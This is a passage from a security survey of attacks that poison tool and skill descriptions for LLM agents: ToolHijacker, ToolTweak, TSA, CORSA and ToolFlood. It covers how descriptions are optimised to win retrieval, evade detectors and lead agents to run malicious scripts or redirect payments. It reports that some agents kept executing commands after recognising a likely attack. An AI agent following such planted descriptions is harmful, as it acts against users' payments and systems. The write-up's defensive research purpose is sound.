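All the models in the Tool-Guard study date from 2025 or earlier, and most of the filter results depend on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are just as old. Known attack texts may not work at all on a newer model. In a small live trial that Shavit ran with a current agent, the standard AgentDojo attack never succeeded, so no defence could have lowered its success rate. A comparison of up-front and on-demand loading that used the same old attack texts would probably have the same problem.

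Attack texts tailored to the task are another matter. Zhang and colleagues tested their program on OpenClaw with three newer models, using skills from its public registry, each a script with a document that explains how to use it. They chose ten skills that security scanners had flagged and whose harmful behaviour they could observe. With the original wording, the agent carried out the harmful action for only one of the ten, whichever model it ran on. They then let their program rewrite each skill, with up to 20 attempts:

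| Model | Original skills that worked as attacks | Rewritten skills that worked as attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The changes were often small. For one skill, it was enough to list installing a malicious package as the first step of the instructions rather than as a missing requirement. For another, the program added a sentence saying that no manual intervention was needed. The agent recognised that the document was probably an attack, but kept running commands without waiting for the user.

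Like a poisoned description, this is third-party text from a tool's provider, and OpenClaw already picks skills from a list of descriptions instead of using all of them at once. That gave no protection here because the user's task called for the malicious skill. The experiment doesn't show whether optimised text in the description of an unused tool could steer a current model. A skill counted as vulnerable if even one attempt in 20 succeeded, so the figures reflect what a persistent attacker can find, not how often a single attempt works.

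## Getting a poisoned tool through the search

An attacker who knows that an agent searches for its tools can write a poisoned definition both to match searches and to steer the model. A definition loaded up front always reaches the model, but one loaded on demand has to be returned by the search while the agent is working on the task the attacker wants to influence.

### One text, two conditions

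For the attack to work in the plumber's case, the search for a payment tool has to return the poisoned definition of `get_weather`, and the model then has to follow the rule in it. The attacker influences both steps with the same few sentences, and wording that helps with one can hurt the other. An embedding turns the whole definition into one list of numbers, so a passage about security notices or file paths makes the definition less similar to a simple request for a payment tool. BM25 gives long texts lower scores, and the words of a command add to the score only if the query also contains them.

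Najjar, Scionis and colleagues (2026), in *Surviving the Router*, measured this conflict for agent skills rather than MCP tools. They gave an agent 75 tasks and a pool of 2,000 honest skills plus one poisoned skill. An attack succeeded if the router, which ranks skills for each task, put the poisoned skill first and the agent then ran a harmful script that came with it. The honest versions of the skills ranked first on every task. After SkillJect, an existing program for writing such attacks, inserted its instructions, they ranked first on only 11% of tasks.

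Najjar and colleagues then built CORSA, which works on the two conditions in turn. A language model rewrites the skill's name, description and instructions until the skill ranks first for as many related tasks as possible. It then goes on rewriting, but now counts only the tasks on which the script also runs. The last column of this table follows from the other two:

| Attack | Skill ranked first | Skill ranked first and script ran | Share of first-ranked skills whose script ran |
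|---|---|---|---|
| SkillJect | 11.0% | 10.0% | 91% |
| CORSA | 32.3% | 22.0% | 68% |

CORSA's skills ranked first about three times as often, but when they did, the agent was less likely to run the script. Some of that drop may be because the extra tasks suited the skill less well. CORSA's overall success rate fell to 5.4% on tasks that the program had not used for its rewriting. The agent ran on GPT-5.4, so an outdated model doesn't explain these low rates.

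Most tool searches don't require a tool to rank first. Anthropic's, for example, returns five tools by default. The conflict can also disappear for other reasons. A regular expression matches any definition that contains the right word, however long it is. Anthropic's search also covers argument names and descriptions, so an attacker can put search words in one field and the rule in another. Claude Code's search ignores the later part of a long description, so an attacker could use the opening to match payment queries and put the rule further down.

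### ToolHijacker

*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolHijacker, an attack designed for both steps. (This is a different team from Shi and colleagues, who proposed Tool-Guard.) The attacker publishes a tool on an open platform and tries to make agents choose it for a particular task, such as checking the weather, however users phrase the request.

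The attacker knows very little about the victim. They can't see the other tools in the catalog, the users' requests, the retriever, the number of results or the model, and they can't send test queries to any of these. Instead, they build a stand-in for the whole system, with invented requests, their own collection of tool definitions, and a retriever and model of their choice. The goal is to find the definition $d$ that solves

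$$\max_{d}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\big[E(q_i,\ \text{Top-}k(q_i;\,D\cup\{d\}))=d\big]$$

where $q_1,\dots,q_m$ are the invented requests, $D$ is the stand-in catalog, and $E$ is the tool that the stand-in model picks from the $k$ results. The bracket counts 1 only if the search returns $d$ and the model then chooses it. Searching for a text that does both at once is difficult, so ToolHijacker splits the description into a part $R$ for retrieval and a part $S$ for selection:

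1. For $R$, a language model receives five invented requests and writes a short, general description of a tool that could answer all of them.
2. For $S$, a language model proposes sentences that favour the tool. The stand-in model chooses between the malicious tool and four others for each request, and the results guide the next proposals.
3. The attacker joins $R$ and $S$ into one description.

A second version uses gradients instead of the language model's proposals to find word changes that would raise the score. The two versions gave broadly similar results, so the figures here are for the simpler one unless stated otherwise.

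Shi, Yuan and colleagues used two tool catalogs, MetaTool with 199 tools and their cleaned version of ToolBench with 9,650. In each catalog they chose seven target tasks, with 100 phrasings per task, and added one malicious tool for each task. An embedding search returned five tools for each request.

| Outcome | MetaTool | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| Search returned the malicious tool | 100% | 95.1% |
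| GPT-4o chose it | 96.4% | 85.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it | 92.4% | 92.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku chose it | 83.4% | 79.6% |

A catalog of almost 10,000 tools gave hardly any protection, because the attacker's tool competed only with tools for the same task. Even when the search returned only one tool, the attack succeeded in 89% of requests for one MetaTool task. It also succeeded with all four embedding retrievers tested on that task.

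Tests on the same task, with GPT-4o, show what each part of the description contributes:

| Description contains | Search returned the tool | GPT-4o chose it |
|---|---|---|
| $R$ and $S$ | 100% | 99% |
| Only $R$ | 100% | 5% |
| Only $S$ | 65% | 63% |

Adding $S$ did not lower the retrieval rate. The two conditions did not conflict, probably because both parts were about the same task. In Najjar and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the added text told the agent to run a script, which had little to do with what the user wanted.

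Five existing defences did little to stop the attack:

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| StruQ | A model trained to follow only instructions from a protected part of its input | Attack succeeded in 99.7% of MetaTool and 92.7% of ToolBench requests |
| SecAlign | A model trained to prefer safe answers when its input contains an injection | Attack succeeded in 96.7% and 90.4% |
| Known-answer detection | A model must repeat a known phrase and ignore the text under test | Missed all 14 descriptions |
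| Perplexity detection | Flags text that a language model finds improbable | Missed all 14 |
| Windowed perplexity detection | Applies the same test to short stretches of text | Missed 13 of 14 |

None of these defences changes what the search returns. Shi, Yuan and colleagues say the defences failed because the descriptions contain no obvious instructions. But in a later reproduction, *Spoofing the Toolbox*, ToolHijacker's descriptions contained explicit instructions to always choose the tool, and a detector built on a language model flagged 85.3% of them. A better detector might therefore have caught many of the original descriptions.

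ToolHijacker's success against embedding search doesn't directly show that it would work against the products described earlier. The retriever it attacked compared tools with the user's full request, while an agent with a search tool usually writes its own short query. Shi, Yuan and colleagues did not test regular expression or BM25 search, and the newest models they attacked date from 2024.

### Winning the choice between similar tools

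Other studies focus on the selection step. In Sneh, Yan and colleagues' *ToolTweak* (2025), the attacker is an ordinary provider who wants agents to call their tool more often than competing tools. They can see every tool in the marketplace, a sample of user queries and how often agents call each tool. They can change their tool's name and description but not its parameters. A language model rewrites the name and description for up to ten rounds, using the share of queries for which the agent chose the tool as feedback.

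Sneh and colleagues took ten tasks from ToolBench, each with five suitable tools and 100 queries. The model always had all five definitions, so no search took place. If the model had no preference, it would call each tool about 20% of the time.

| Model | No attack | ToolTweak | Fixed boast |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.0% | 73.6% | 76.4% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 89.5% |
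| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9% | 48.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 19.9% | 45.9% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 19.8% | 34.0% | 38.1% |

The last column shows results for a standard passage of self-praise that Sneh and colleagues appended to every description. It beat the optimised text on five of the six models, which suggests that persuading these models took little skill. The ToolTweak figures are the best of up to ten rounds, so they partly reflect luck.

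Having a model rewrite every description in neutral language worked well against the boast, cutting Grok's rate from 89.4% to 22.7%. It was less effective against ToolTweak, where DeepSeek's rate fell from 81.6% to 48.6%, then rose to 59.7% when the attacker optimised against the rewritten text.

*Spoofing the Toolbox*, from October 2026, presents TSA, an attack meant to produce descriptions that look honest. A small model, Qwen3-8B, writes ten variants of a legitimate tool's description, eight of which include a sentence urging the agent to choose the tool. A stand-in agent running on Llama-3.3-70B then picks a tool for each test request. The program revises the text differently depending on whether the agent picks the honest tool, the malicious copy, some other tool or none. It also gives the small model examples of earlier successes and failures, and a score for how natural each variant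 sounds. The process takes about four and a half minutes per tool.

The study tested TSA and ToolHijacker side by side on TSABench, a new set of tools from real MCP servers:

| Attack | ASR on Llama-3.3-70B, 10 tools | ASR on GPT-5, 10 tools | Flagged by the language-model detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolHijacker | 75.2% | 80.9% | 85.3% |
| TSA | 88.7% | 92.1% | 0% |

Four other detectors caught at most 4.25% of TSA's descriptions. People who ranked six descriptions from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6) gave TSA's an average rank of 4.00 and the honest ones 4.03. So a defender can't count on people or the available tools to recognise this kind of text.

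The competing tools in TSA were easier to beat than their number suggests, however. Each test placed the honest tool, its malicious copy and at least eight randomly chosen tools directly in the prompt, and usually only two of them could do the job. The rate was still 75.9% when three honest tools fitted the request, but a real search would return the closest matches rather than random tools. The malicious text paraphrases the honest tool's description, so a search that finds one would probably find the other, though the experiments did not test this.

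As *ToolFlood* (2026) points out, ToolHijacker and ToolTweak both depend on competition among the tools that a search has returned.

### Being read without being called

ToolHijacker, ToolTweak and TSA all count an attack as successful when the agent chooses or calls the attacker's tool. Their success rates don't measure zero-invocation attacks, which have a different aim.

Getting a poisoned tool through the search is easier in one respect, because the tool only has to appear in the results. It doesn't have to be better than the bank's `make_payment` or even look useful, and fifth place may work as well as first. When ToolHijacker's descriptions had just the $R$ part, the search returned them every time, but GPT-4o chose them 5% of the time. An attacker could replace $S$ with a rule about payments and so get the agent to read the description, even if it seldom calls the tool.

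In another respect it is harder, because the model has to change how it uses somebody else's tool. Newer models may be better at resisting this than at resisting self-praise. A sentence calling a tool reliable looks like ordinary marketing, and choosing that tool need not seem harmful to the model. TSA reached its highest rate on GPT-5, the best-known of the models it attacked. A rule that sends every payment to one account looks much more like an attack, and Shaikh and Montaruli found in their July 2026 tests that some recent models rarely carry out known attacks.

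Li and colleagues optimised descriptions for zero-invocation attacks, but those descriptions were in context from the start, so they didn't have to be found by a search. None of these studies optimises one description both to be found and to manipulate the model. The missing test would use a description optimised to turn up in searches for payment tools and to change the payment once the model has read it.

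Retrieval looks like the smaller obstacle, though no one has tested this yet. The search returned ToolHijacker's tools almost every time, and a rule about payments contains payment words, which should help it match. The main reason for doubt is that the instructions in Najjar and colleagues' study pushed the skill down the ranking.

### Which retrievers are easiest to fool

A regular expression can't follow instructions in the text it searches, but an attacker can easily write a tool definition that matches one. Anthropic says that Claude uses broad patterns, so a single mention of "payment" in any searched field usually makes a tool match a payment query. The search returns at most five matches, and Anthropic doesn't document how it chooses them when there are more. An attacker therefore can't know whether repeating the word would help, and a developer can't know whether the search will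 return the genuine tool.

BM25 can't obey instructions either, but repeating a query word in a description raises its score, up to a point. The poisoned weather tool in the earlier example mentioned "payment" twice and ranked below the bank's tool. With six mentions in its 80 words, it would score 5.07 and rank just above the bank's 4.98. A weather description that says "payment" six times would look odd to anyone who read it. A subtler method is to include several words a query might contain, such as "transfer", "invoice" and "account", because each adds to the score. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026), a study of document search, found that planting the query's words explained most of the damage to BM25 rankings. A filter based on word overlap reduced the exposure but made search worse on clean collections. This matters because both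 Codex and Hermes use BM25, as Barbaste and colleagues found.

When the search uses embeddings, the attacker needs to match the meaning of the query. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, appended about 20 tokens to each of 100 popular skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry. They chose the tokens by trial and error to raise the skill's similarity to a query such as "email". They then ranked each altered skill against the top 20 skills in its category, where it would reach the top five about a quarter of the time by chance. The altered skills reached the top five 65% of the time when the attacker could test them on the embedding model the search used. They did so only 24–28% of the time, no better than chance, when the attacker had to tune the tokens on a different embedding model.

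ToolHijacker's tools did much better with retrievers that the attacker had never tested. Their $R$ part was a plain description of what the tool does, which any good embedding model should place near a matching request. The tokens that Saha and colleagues chose exploited details of one model.

Another test used a score modelled on ClawHub's own, which combines shared words, similarity of meaning and the number of downloads. Altered skills beat the baseline in 94% of cases at launch, when they had no downloads, but in only 40% an hour later. A signal that doesn't come from the provider's text can therefore limit the effect of clever wording, although attackers could fake downloads. Anthropic's documentation mentions no such signal for tool search.

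Najjar and colleagues compared several kinds of router directly. They optimised a poisoned skill against each of three, using one harmful script per router:

| Router | Skill ranked first | Skill ranked first and script ran |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 51.8% | 31.4% |
| SkillRouter, an embedding search followed by a reranker | 38.3% | 23.3% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | 26.5% | 16.4% |

BM25 was the easiest target, although one script per router is weak evidence. Skills optimised for BM25 also ranked first on 37.8% of tasks with SkillRouter and 20.3% with OpenAI's embeddings, so an attacker who guesses the wrong retriever may still succeed. A fourth system pairs a Qwen3 embedding model with a Qwen3 reranker, which reads the query together with each candidate and re-sorts the candidates. This system put the poisoned skills first only 10–15% of the time, but Najjar and colleagues did not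 optimise any skills against it, so it may be less robust than it looks.

Rerankers and other model-based selectors are also vulnerable to text that addresses them directly. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026) describes an exercise in which people inspected search results for "Tylenol", a painkiller. The organisers had added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the title and summary of an unrelated biography, which normally ranked 17th. This moved it into the five results that participants saw, because the ranking model, MonoT5, is sensitive to words from its own prompt. Rai's gateway router had the same kind of weakness. OpenAI's hosted search is also a model-based selector, because the agent's own model chooses the namespaces.

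Replacing keyword search with a more capable model could help the agent find the right tool, but it could also give the attacker something new to manipulate.

### Keywords in honest descriptions

A description written to attract searches isn't in itself a sign of malice. Anthropic advises developers to use common keywords and to refine their descriptions by monitoring which tools Claude discovers. ToolTweak's procedure is much the same, and Sneh and colleagues compare it with A/B testing, the routine practice of trying two versions and keeping the more successful one.

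A more useful warning sign is a tool that turns up in searches unrelated to its function. A developer could search the catalog with typical queries for sensitive tasks, such as payments or sending email, and look for results that don't belong, such as a weather tool among the payment results. This check wouldn't catch a hostile payment tool, because it would belong in those results.

Scanning the text for hidden instructions catches some of the rest. Najjar and colleagues tried two skill scanners, and both missed every attack when they used only fixed rules. With Qwen3.8-27B added, the better scanner flagged 19 of CORSA's 24 poisoned skills and 4.2% of the benign ones.

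### Who writes the query

In ToolHijacker's tests, the search query was the user's request, which the attacker couldn't influence. In agent-run search, the model writes the query, so text in its context can affect the wording. For example, a hostile provider could claim in its server instructions that its tools are needed for every payment.

Tool outputs can also help a poisoned tool get through the search. Suppose the weather service returns a forecast with a remark that payments now require a tool with an unusual name. If the model includes this name in its next query, the search will almost certainly return the hostile tool, because BM25 gives rare words more weight. A word that occurs in only one of 100 tools has an IDF of 4.21, compared with 3.11 for "payment" in the earlier example. In Claude Code, the model can also skip the ranking and select a tool by its exact name.

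This method would remove the conflict between the two conditions, because the attacker could put the search term in the forecast and write the definition purely to steer the model. The poisoned description wouldn't need to mention payments before its rule, which could be any length.

The method was not tested in any of the attacks in this section. The closest evidence comes from AgentDojo, where instructions hidden in tool outputs often worked on an unprotected GPT-4o, but such instructions failed against a current agent in Shavit's small trial. A search is also a tool call, and it looks less risky than a payment or an email, so a model that refuses to change an account number might still search for a tool.

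The attacker also needs to get text into the session before the payment. If the agent has already called the weather service, the service's output could try to change the payment directly. Using the search to load a poisoned tool makes most sense if the model would distrust an instruction in a forecast but trust the same instruction in a tool definition.

If `make_payment` stays loaded, the agent has no reason to search before it pays the plumber, so a search for another payment tool would stand out in the log.

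## Filling the search results with hostile tools

If the developer has deferred `make_payment` along with every other tool, the agent has to search for it before paying the plumber. A search returns a limited number of tools, five by default in Anthropic's API, so an attacker can try to fill all five places. If the attacker succeeds, the agent will read only the attacker's definitions and may never find the bank's tool.

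With up-front loading, hostile tools can't keep the legitimate one out of the context. If an attacker adds fifty payment tools, the model may well choose one of them, but `make_payment` is still there, and a user who names the bank can still steer the model to it. When a search returns only hostile tools, naming the bank helps only if it leads the agent to search again.

### When every result is hostile

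Hussein Jawad and Nicolas Brunel named this state top-k domination in *ToolFlood*. Let $D(q)$ be the number of attacker's tools among the $k$ results for a query $q$. The attacker dominates the search when $D(q)=k$. The top-k domination rate (TDR) is the share of queries in a test set $Q$ for which this happens:

$$\text{TDR}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbb{1}\big[D(q)=k\big]$$

Jawad and Brunel count an attack as successful if the agent chooses one of the attacker's tools. On a dominated query, all $k$ results are hostile, so the attack succeeds if the agent chooses any tool. If the agent always chooses one, the attack success rate (ASR) is therefore at least as high as the TDR, and queries with only one to four hostile results can raise it further.

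This holds only if the model uses a tool. GPT-4o declined to use one for 7.0% of queries under attack, compared with 2.0% without an attack, and in one test its ASR was 84.8% although the TDR was 89.4%. A model that declines avoids the hostile tool but doesn't complete the user's task.

The ASR is a lower bound on how often a search exposes the model to hostile text. The agent can only choose a tool that the search returned, so in every successful attack at least one hostile definition reached the model.

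Filling all five places with hostile tools could stop a zero-invocation attack from working, because a poisoned description with a rule about `make_payment` works only if the agent can call `make_payment`. The attacker would then have to get the agent to call a hostile tool instead.

### From documents to tools

The idea comes from document search. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents and gives the best matches to a language model, which uses them to answer a question. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) showed that an attacker could choose the model's answer to a particular question by planting texts in the collection. The attack succeeded 90% of the time with five planted texts per question in a collection of millions. The attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) needed only one text per question.

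Both attacks target questions one at a time, which takes a lot of work if users can phrase the same request in hundreds of ways. ToolFlood instead searches for tool descriptions that are each close to many likely queries. A language model writes candidate tools to fit small groups of sample queries. A program then selects from these one at a time, choosing the tool that is close to the most queries that still need hostile tools, until every sample query has five nearby. The attacker dominates a query if at least five hostile tools are closer to it than any honest tool.

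The attacker needs sample queries and an embedding model, but doesn't need access to the legitimate tools or the victim's search system. Writing the tools cost about 25 cents in model fees, and choosing among them took about ten minutes on an ordinary Apple computer. The main obstacle is getting the tools into the catalog.

### How many tools it takes

Jawad and Brunel tested the attack on ToolBench, a catalog of 11,759 tools, with an embedding search that returned five tools. They defined ten tasks, such as checking air quality or sending text messages, and wrote 150 queries for each. They built the attack from 100 of these and measured it on the other 50.

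| Attack | Hostile tools added | TDR | ASR, range over three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted tools | 200 | 0% | 0.2–1.0% |
| PoisonedRAG, adapted to tools | 100 | 82% | 90.9–92.0% |
| ToolFlood | 145 on average | 91% | 94.6–96.1% |

The first row shows that adding more tools does almost nothing. The last row shows that 145 well-placed tools, about 1.2% of the catalog, can hide the legitimate ones for most queries. But the 145 appears to be an average per task, since the adapted PoisonedRAG uses 100 tools, the same as the number of sample queries for a single task. At that rate, dominating all ten tasks would take about 1,450 tools, or 12% of the catalog.

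The figures are less certain than they appear in the table, since two other runs with nearly the same setup gave a TDR of 82% and 86%. The models that chose the tools were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, all old by late 2026. Their age matters less here than in most of the earlier studies, because a better model still can't choose a tool it never received, though it could notice that something is wrong and decline, or search again.

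Smaller floods also worked:

| Hostile tools | ToolFlood TDR | ToolFlood ASR | PoisonedRAG TDR | PoisonedRAG ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | 64% | 15% | 54% |
| 10 | 61% | 81% | 38% | 67% |
| 25 | 81% | 93% | 72% | 88% |

With only five tools, the attacker dominated the results of fewer than a third of the searches, but the agent still chose one of the attacker's tools almost two thirds of the time. An attacker who only wants the agent to call their tool therefore doesn't need to keep competing tools out of the search results.

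These results conflict with a breakdown by task in the same paper. With 30 hostile tools, the TDR in the breakdown averages 41% across the ten tasks, ranging from 16% for financial questions to 72% for air quality, but elsewhere the paper gives 84% to 88% for the same number of tools. The ASR in the breakdown averages 79%, against about 92% elsewhere. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The small-budget figures are still good evidence that a few dozen hostile tools can be chosen most of the time, but they don't reliably show how often those tools keep every honest tool out of the search results.

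The attack also worked on search systems it was not tuned for. Jawad and Brunel chose the hostile tools using one embedding model and attacked searches that ran on others, including one trained specifically to match queries with tools. With 30 hostile tools, the ASR stayed between 89% and 96% and the TDR between 69% and 87%. A small, freely available model worked as well for the attacker as a large commercial one.

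*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in document search. Passages tuned to fool one retriever were largely ineffective against retrievers built on newer language models when the attacker had no access to those retrievers. The results probably differ because ToolFlood's descriptions, like ToolHijacker's, are plain sentences and not text tuned to one model.

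Rephrasing the query made little difference. Agents usually write short queries, so the most relevant test cut each query to eight words. With 100 hostile tools, this lowered the TDR from 89.4% to 78.0%, but it lowered the ASR by less than two points. None of these tests used queries written by an agent.

Returning more results (a higher $k$) makes them harder for an attacker to dominate. When the attacker had prepared for five results and the search returned ten, the TDR fell from 82% to 52% and the ASR from 92% to 80%. An attacker who prepared for ten got the TDR back to 82%, but needed 311 tools instead of 145. However, a longer list also puts more unused definitions into the model's context, so a single poisoned description is more likely to be included.

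### Six defences

Jawad and Brunel tried six defences on ToolBench, with 100 hostile tools, five results and GPT-4o:

| Defence | What it does | TDR | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 89.4% | 84.8% |
| Llama Prompt Guard | Removes tools whose text a classifier flags as prompt injection | 89.4% | 84.8% |
| Hybrid search | Combines BM25 with embedding similarity | 85.6% | 84.2% |
| Deduplication | Drops a result that is nearly identical to a higher-ranked one | 74.6% | 83.6% |
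| Diversity reranking | Prefers results that differ from each other | 40.2% | 74.6% |
| Reputation | Adds a score for the publisher's standing | 56.2% | 68.8% |
| Publisher cap | Allows at most two results per publisher | 0.0% | 41.4% |

The classifier changed nothing because the descriptions contain no instructions for it to find. Each one describes a plausible tool, and the harm comes from their number and position. Hybrid search barely helped, presumably because a description written to suit a query also shares words with it. Deduplication catches copies, but ToolFlood picks tools that cover different queries, so few are close enough to count as duplicates.

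Diversity reranking, known as maximal marginal relevance, goes further than deduplication. It takes the 50 best matches and picks the final five one at a time, each time choosing the tool $t$ with the highest value of

$$\lambda\, s(q,t)-(1-\lambda)\max_{t'\in C} s(t,t')$$

where $s$ is similarity, $C$ is the set of tools already picked, and $\lambda$ was 0.5. The second term penalises a tool for resembling one that is already in the list. It brought honest tools back into most lists, but it has no way to tell them from hostile ones. The first pick has nothing to be compared with, so it is simply the closest match, which was almost always hostile. For a query about tracking learning progress, four of the five results were hostile before reranking and one afterwards, but that one was still at the top. For another, about planning a language-learning schedule, four of the five remained hostile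 because they covered different subtopics.

The reputation defence gave 70% of the weight to similarity and 30% to reputation. Every honest tool had a reputation of 1 and every hostile tool 0.3, so a hostile tool had to be 0.30 more similar to the query than an honest tool to outrank it. That is a large handicap, but the attacker still won 68.8% of the choices. A real catalog would probably do worse, because its operators can't know in advance which publishers deserve a low score. New honest publishers would start with low scores, while an attacker could build up a good reputation before turning hostile.

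The publisher cap was the only defence that stopped hostile tools from dominating the search results. All 100 hostile tools came from one account, so the cap limited them to two of the five places. The ASR of 41.4% is close to the 40% expected if the agent chose at random among two hostile tools and three honest ones.

The cap's effectiveness depends on how the catalog identifies publishers. To fill $k$ places under a cap of $c$ results per publisher, an attacker needs $\lceil k/c\rceil$ accounts. For five places and a cap of two, that is three accounts. If accounts are free, the attacker can get around the cap in a few minutes. Jawad and Brunel make the same point, but they didn't test an attacker with several accounts or any combination of the defences.

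A cap can also slow legitimate tasks. An agent that needs three tools from the bank would get only two in one search and have to search again.

The cap offers much less protection against zero-invocation attacks, because a poisoned rule needs only one place in the results to enter the context and the cap leaves the attacker two. The cap and the diversity reranking also bring legitimate tools back into the results, which restores the mixed list that such an attack needs, with the bank's `make_payment` next to a hostile description.

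### What a publisher identity costs

ToolFlood assumes that an attacker can publish hundreds of tools. Jawad and Brunel consider this realistic for open directories such as the official MCP Registry, Smithery, Glama and mcp.so.

The official registry, which is still in preview, requires publishers to prove that they control a GitHub account or a web domain, which becomes part of the server's name. According to Model Context Protocol, logging in with a personal GitHub account is enough to publish under that account's name. Model Context Protocol's *Quickstart* shows a single command that publishes a server, which can then be found through the registry's search. The check prevents a stranger from publishing under the bank's name, but it doesn't prevent one person from opening several accounts.

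Moderation happens mostly after publication. When the registry launched, its maintainers planned to remove malicious or spam servers that community members flagged (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers do remove mass-created spam, such as one server submitted repeatedly under different names. They don't remove servers for doing the same thing as other servers, so they could mistake a flood of varied payment tools for permitted overlap. A removed server's entry stays available through the registry's programming interface with the status "deleted", and each directory that copied it has to drop it separately. The maintainers are considering stricter rate limits and automated spam detection.

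A flood of hostile tools might not look unusual in the registry, which is already growing quickly. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 16,548 servers in mid-July 2026 and 24,135 in late August, a net gain of about 195 a day. An attacker could also put all the hostile tools on one server. Afsar managed to start 195 servers from a random sample, and the largest offered 300 tools, but the median was eight and only two offered more than 100. A directory that looked closely at any server with more than 100 tools would therefore have little to review, although the attacker could respond by splitting the tools among several servers.

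Attackers can also take over identities that already have a history, which would defeat a reputation score as well as a cap. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, studied 67,057 servers from six registries in mid-2025. They found 212 listings that pointed to deleted GitHub accounts whose names anyone could register again, and 304 that an attacker could take over because the owner had renamed the account. Owners had also mistakenly published nine GitHub access tokens in their configuration examples, and five still worked.

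However, flooding the registry doesn't by itself flood an agent's search results. The official registry lists servers with short descriptions, not their individual tools. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* tells agent applications to use other directories, such as marketplaces, rather than connect to the registry directly. For the attack to work as tested, a marketplace has to collect the tool definitions automatically, and an agent has to search all of them without a person choosing the servers first.

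Such a catalog could also be much larger than ToolBench. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, contacted public MCP servers in November 2026 and found 98,542 that offered tools without a login. These servers listed about 1.18 million tools, a hundred times as many as ToolBench. A catalog of that size is more likely to contain an honest tool very close to any given query, and an attacker needs five tools that are closer still to dominate the results. Size should therefore give some protection against domination, although an attacker can still easily place a single hostile result. The ToolFlood results support this only weakly. Tasks whose queries were further from any honest tool tended to be easier to dominate, but there were only ten tasks.

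### A user's own servers and vetted catalogs

Most of the products described so far search only the servers that a user or developer has connected. An attacker has to persuade somebody to connect a hostile server, but one is enough to flood the search results. The weather service could offer fifty more tools that mention payments. A regular expression search for `pay` would then match 51 tools, and if it returned five at random, `make_payment` would be among them only about 10% of the time.

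Capping the number of search results from each server works well here, because the weather service can't create a second identity unless the user connects another server. A developer can build this cap into a custom search tool. The cap should group tools by connected server, which the application can identify itself, and not by publisher names in the tools' own text.

An agent can also get around a flood in ways that ToolFlood did not test. ToolFlood ran one search per test query, but an agent can search again with the bank's name or ask for more results. In Claude Code, the model can find `mcp__bank__make_payment` in the list of deferred tool names and load it by name, which makes an honest tool hard to hide. OpenAI's namespaces have a similar effect, because if the bank's tools are in their own group, the model can open that group no matter how many tools the weather service adds to its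 own.

In a vetted catalog, a person or a process reviews servers before they appear in search results. Anthropic reviews servers when developers submit them to its directories and continues to review them afterwards. Stacklok sets minimum thresholds for servers in its ToolHive registry, such as the number of maintainers, and re-evaluates the servers regularly. Open directories can also monitor their publishers. For example, OpenClaw checks the accounts on ClawHub daily for signs of abuse and can hold back their listings or ban the accounts.

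Jawad and Brunel don't claim that their results apply to vetted catalogs. They point out that verifying a publisher doesn't limit where its descriptions land in the search, and that attackers sometimes hijack verified publishers. In September 2025, a worm used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of more than 500 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. In May 2026, attackers took over the TanStack project's release process and published 84 malicious versions of its packages, all with valid proof of origin. A per-publisher cap would stop a single hijacked publisher from filling a whole list of results, but not from placing a poisoned description in one.

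## What discovery costs

Vendors built tool search to save tokens, so a developer may turn it on without thinking about poisoned descriptions. The agent then has to search for its tools, which takes extra turns and sometimes fails. If it keeps missing tools, the developer will probably go back to loading all definitions up front and lose the protection against poisoned ones.

### Tokens

In its November 2025 announcement, Anthropic counted the tokens in the tool definitions of five MCP servers. GitHub's 35 tools took about 26,000 tokens, Slack's 11 about 21,000, and the 12 tools of Sentry, Grafana and Splunk about 8,000 together. In total, the 58 tools took about 55,000 tokens before the user had typed anything. Slack's definitions averaged about 1,900 tokens each, far above the 200 to 400 in Anthropic's Agent SDK guide, so the number of tools only roughly predicts how many tokens their definitions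 take.

According to Anthropic, tool search typically cuts the tokens used by tool definitions by over 85%. In its example, a search tool of about 500 tokens and three to five retrieved definitions totalling about 3,000 tokens replaced 72,000 tokens of definitions. The reduction applies to the context after one search, before any work. The conversation and tool results add to the tokens a whole task uses.

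OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that tool search cut total token use by 47% on 250 tasks from MCP Atlas, a public benchmark. OpenAI ran the tasks with 36 servers connected, once with every function in context and once with all the servers behind tool search. This result is compatible with Anthropic's 85% because the two companies counted different things. OpenAI's figure is better for estimating a bill because it covers whole tasks.

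The saving also depends on the size of the catalog. Microsoft, which offers tool search in its Foundry platform, measured the saving on ToolRet, a benchmark with more than 44,000 tools. Token use fell by more than 60% when the model had access to 50 of these tools and by more than 97% when it had access to 1,000. According to *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), MCP definitions took up 40% of one coding agent's context budget at startup, and loading them on demand brought this below 5%.

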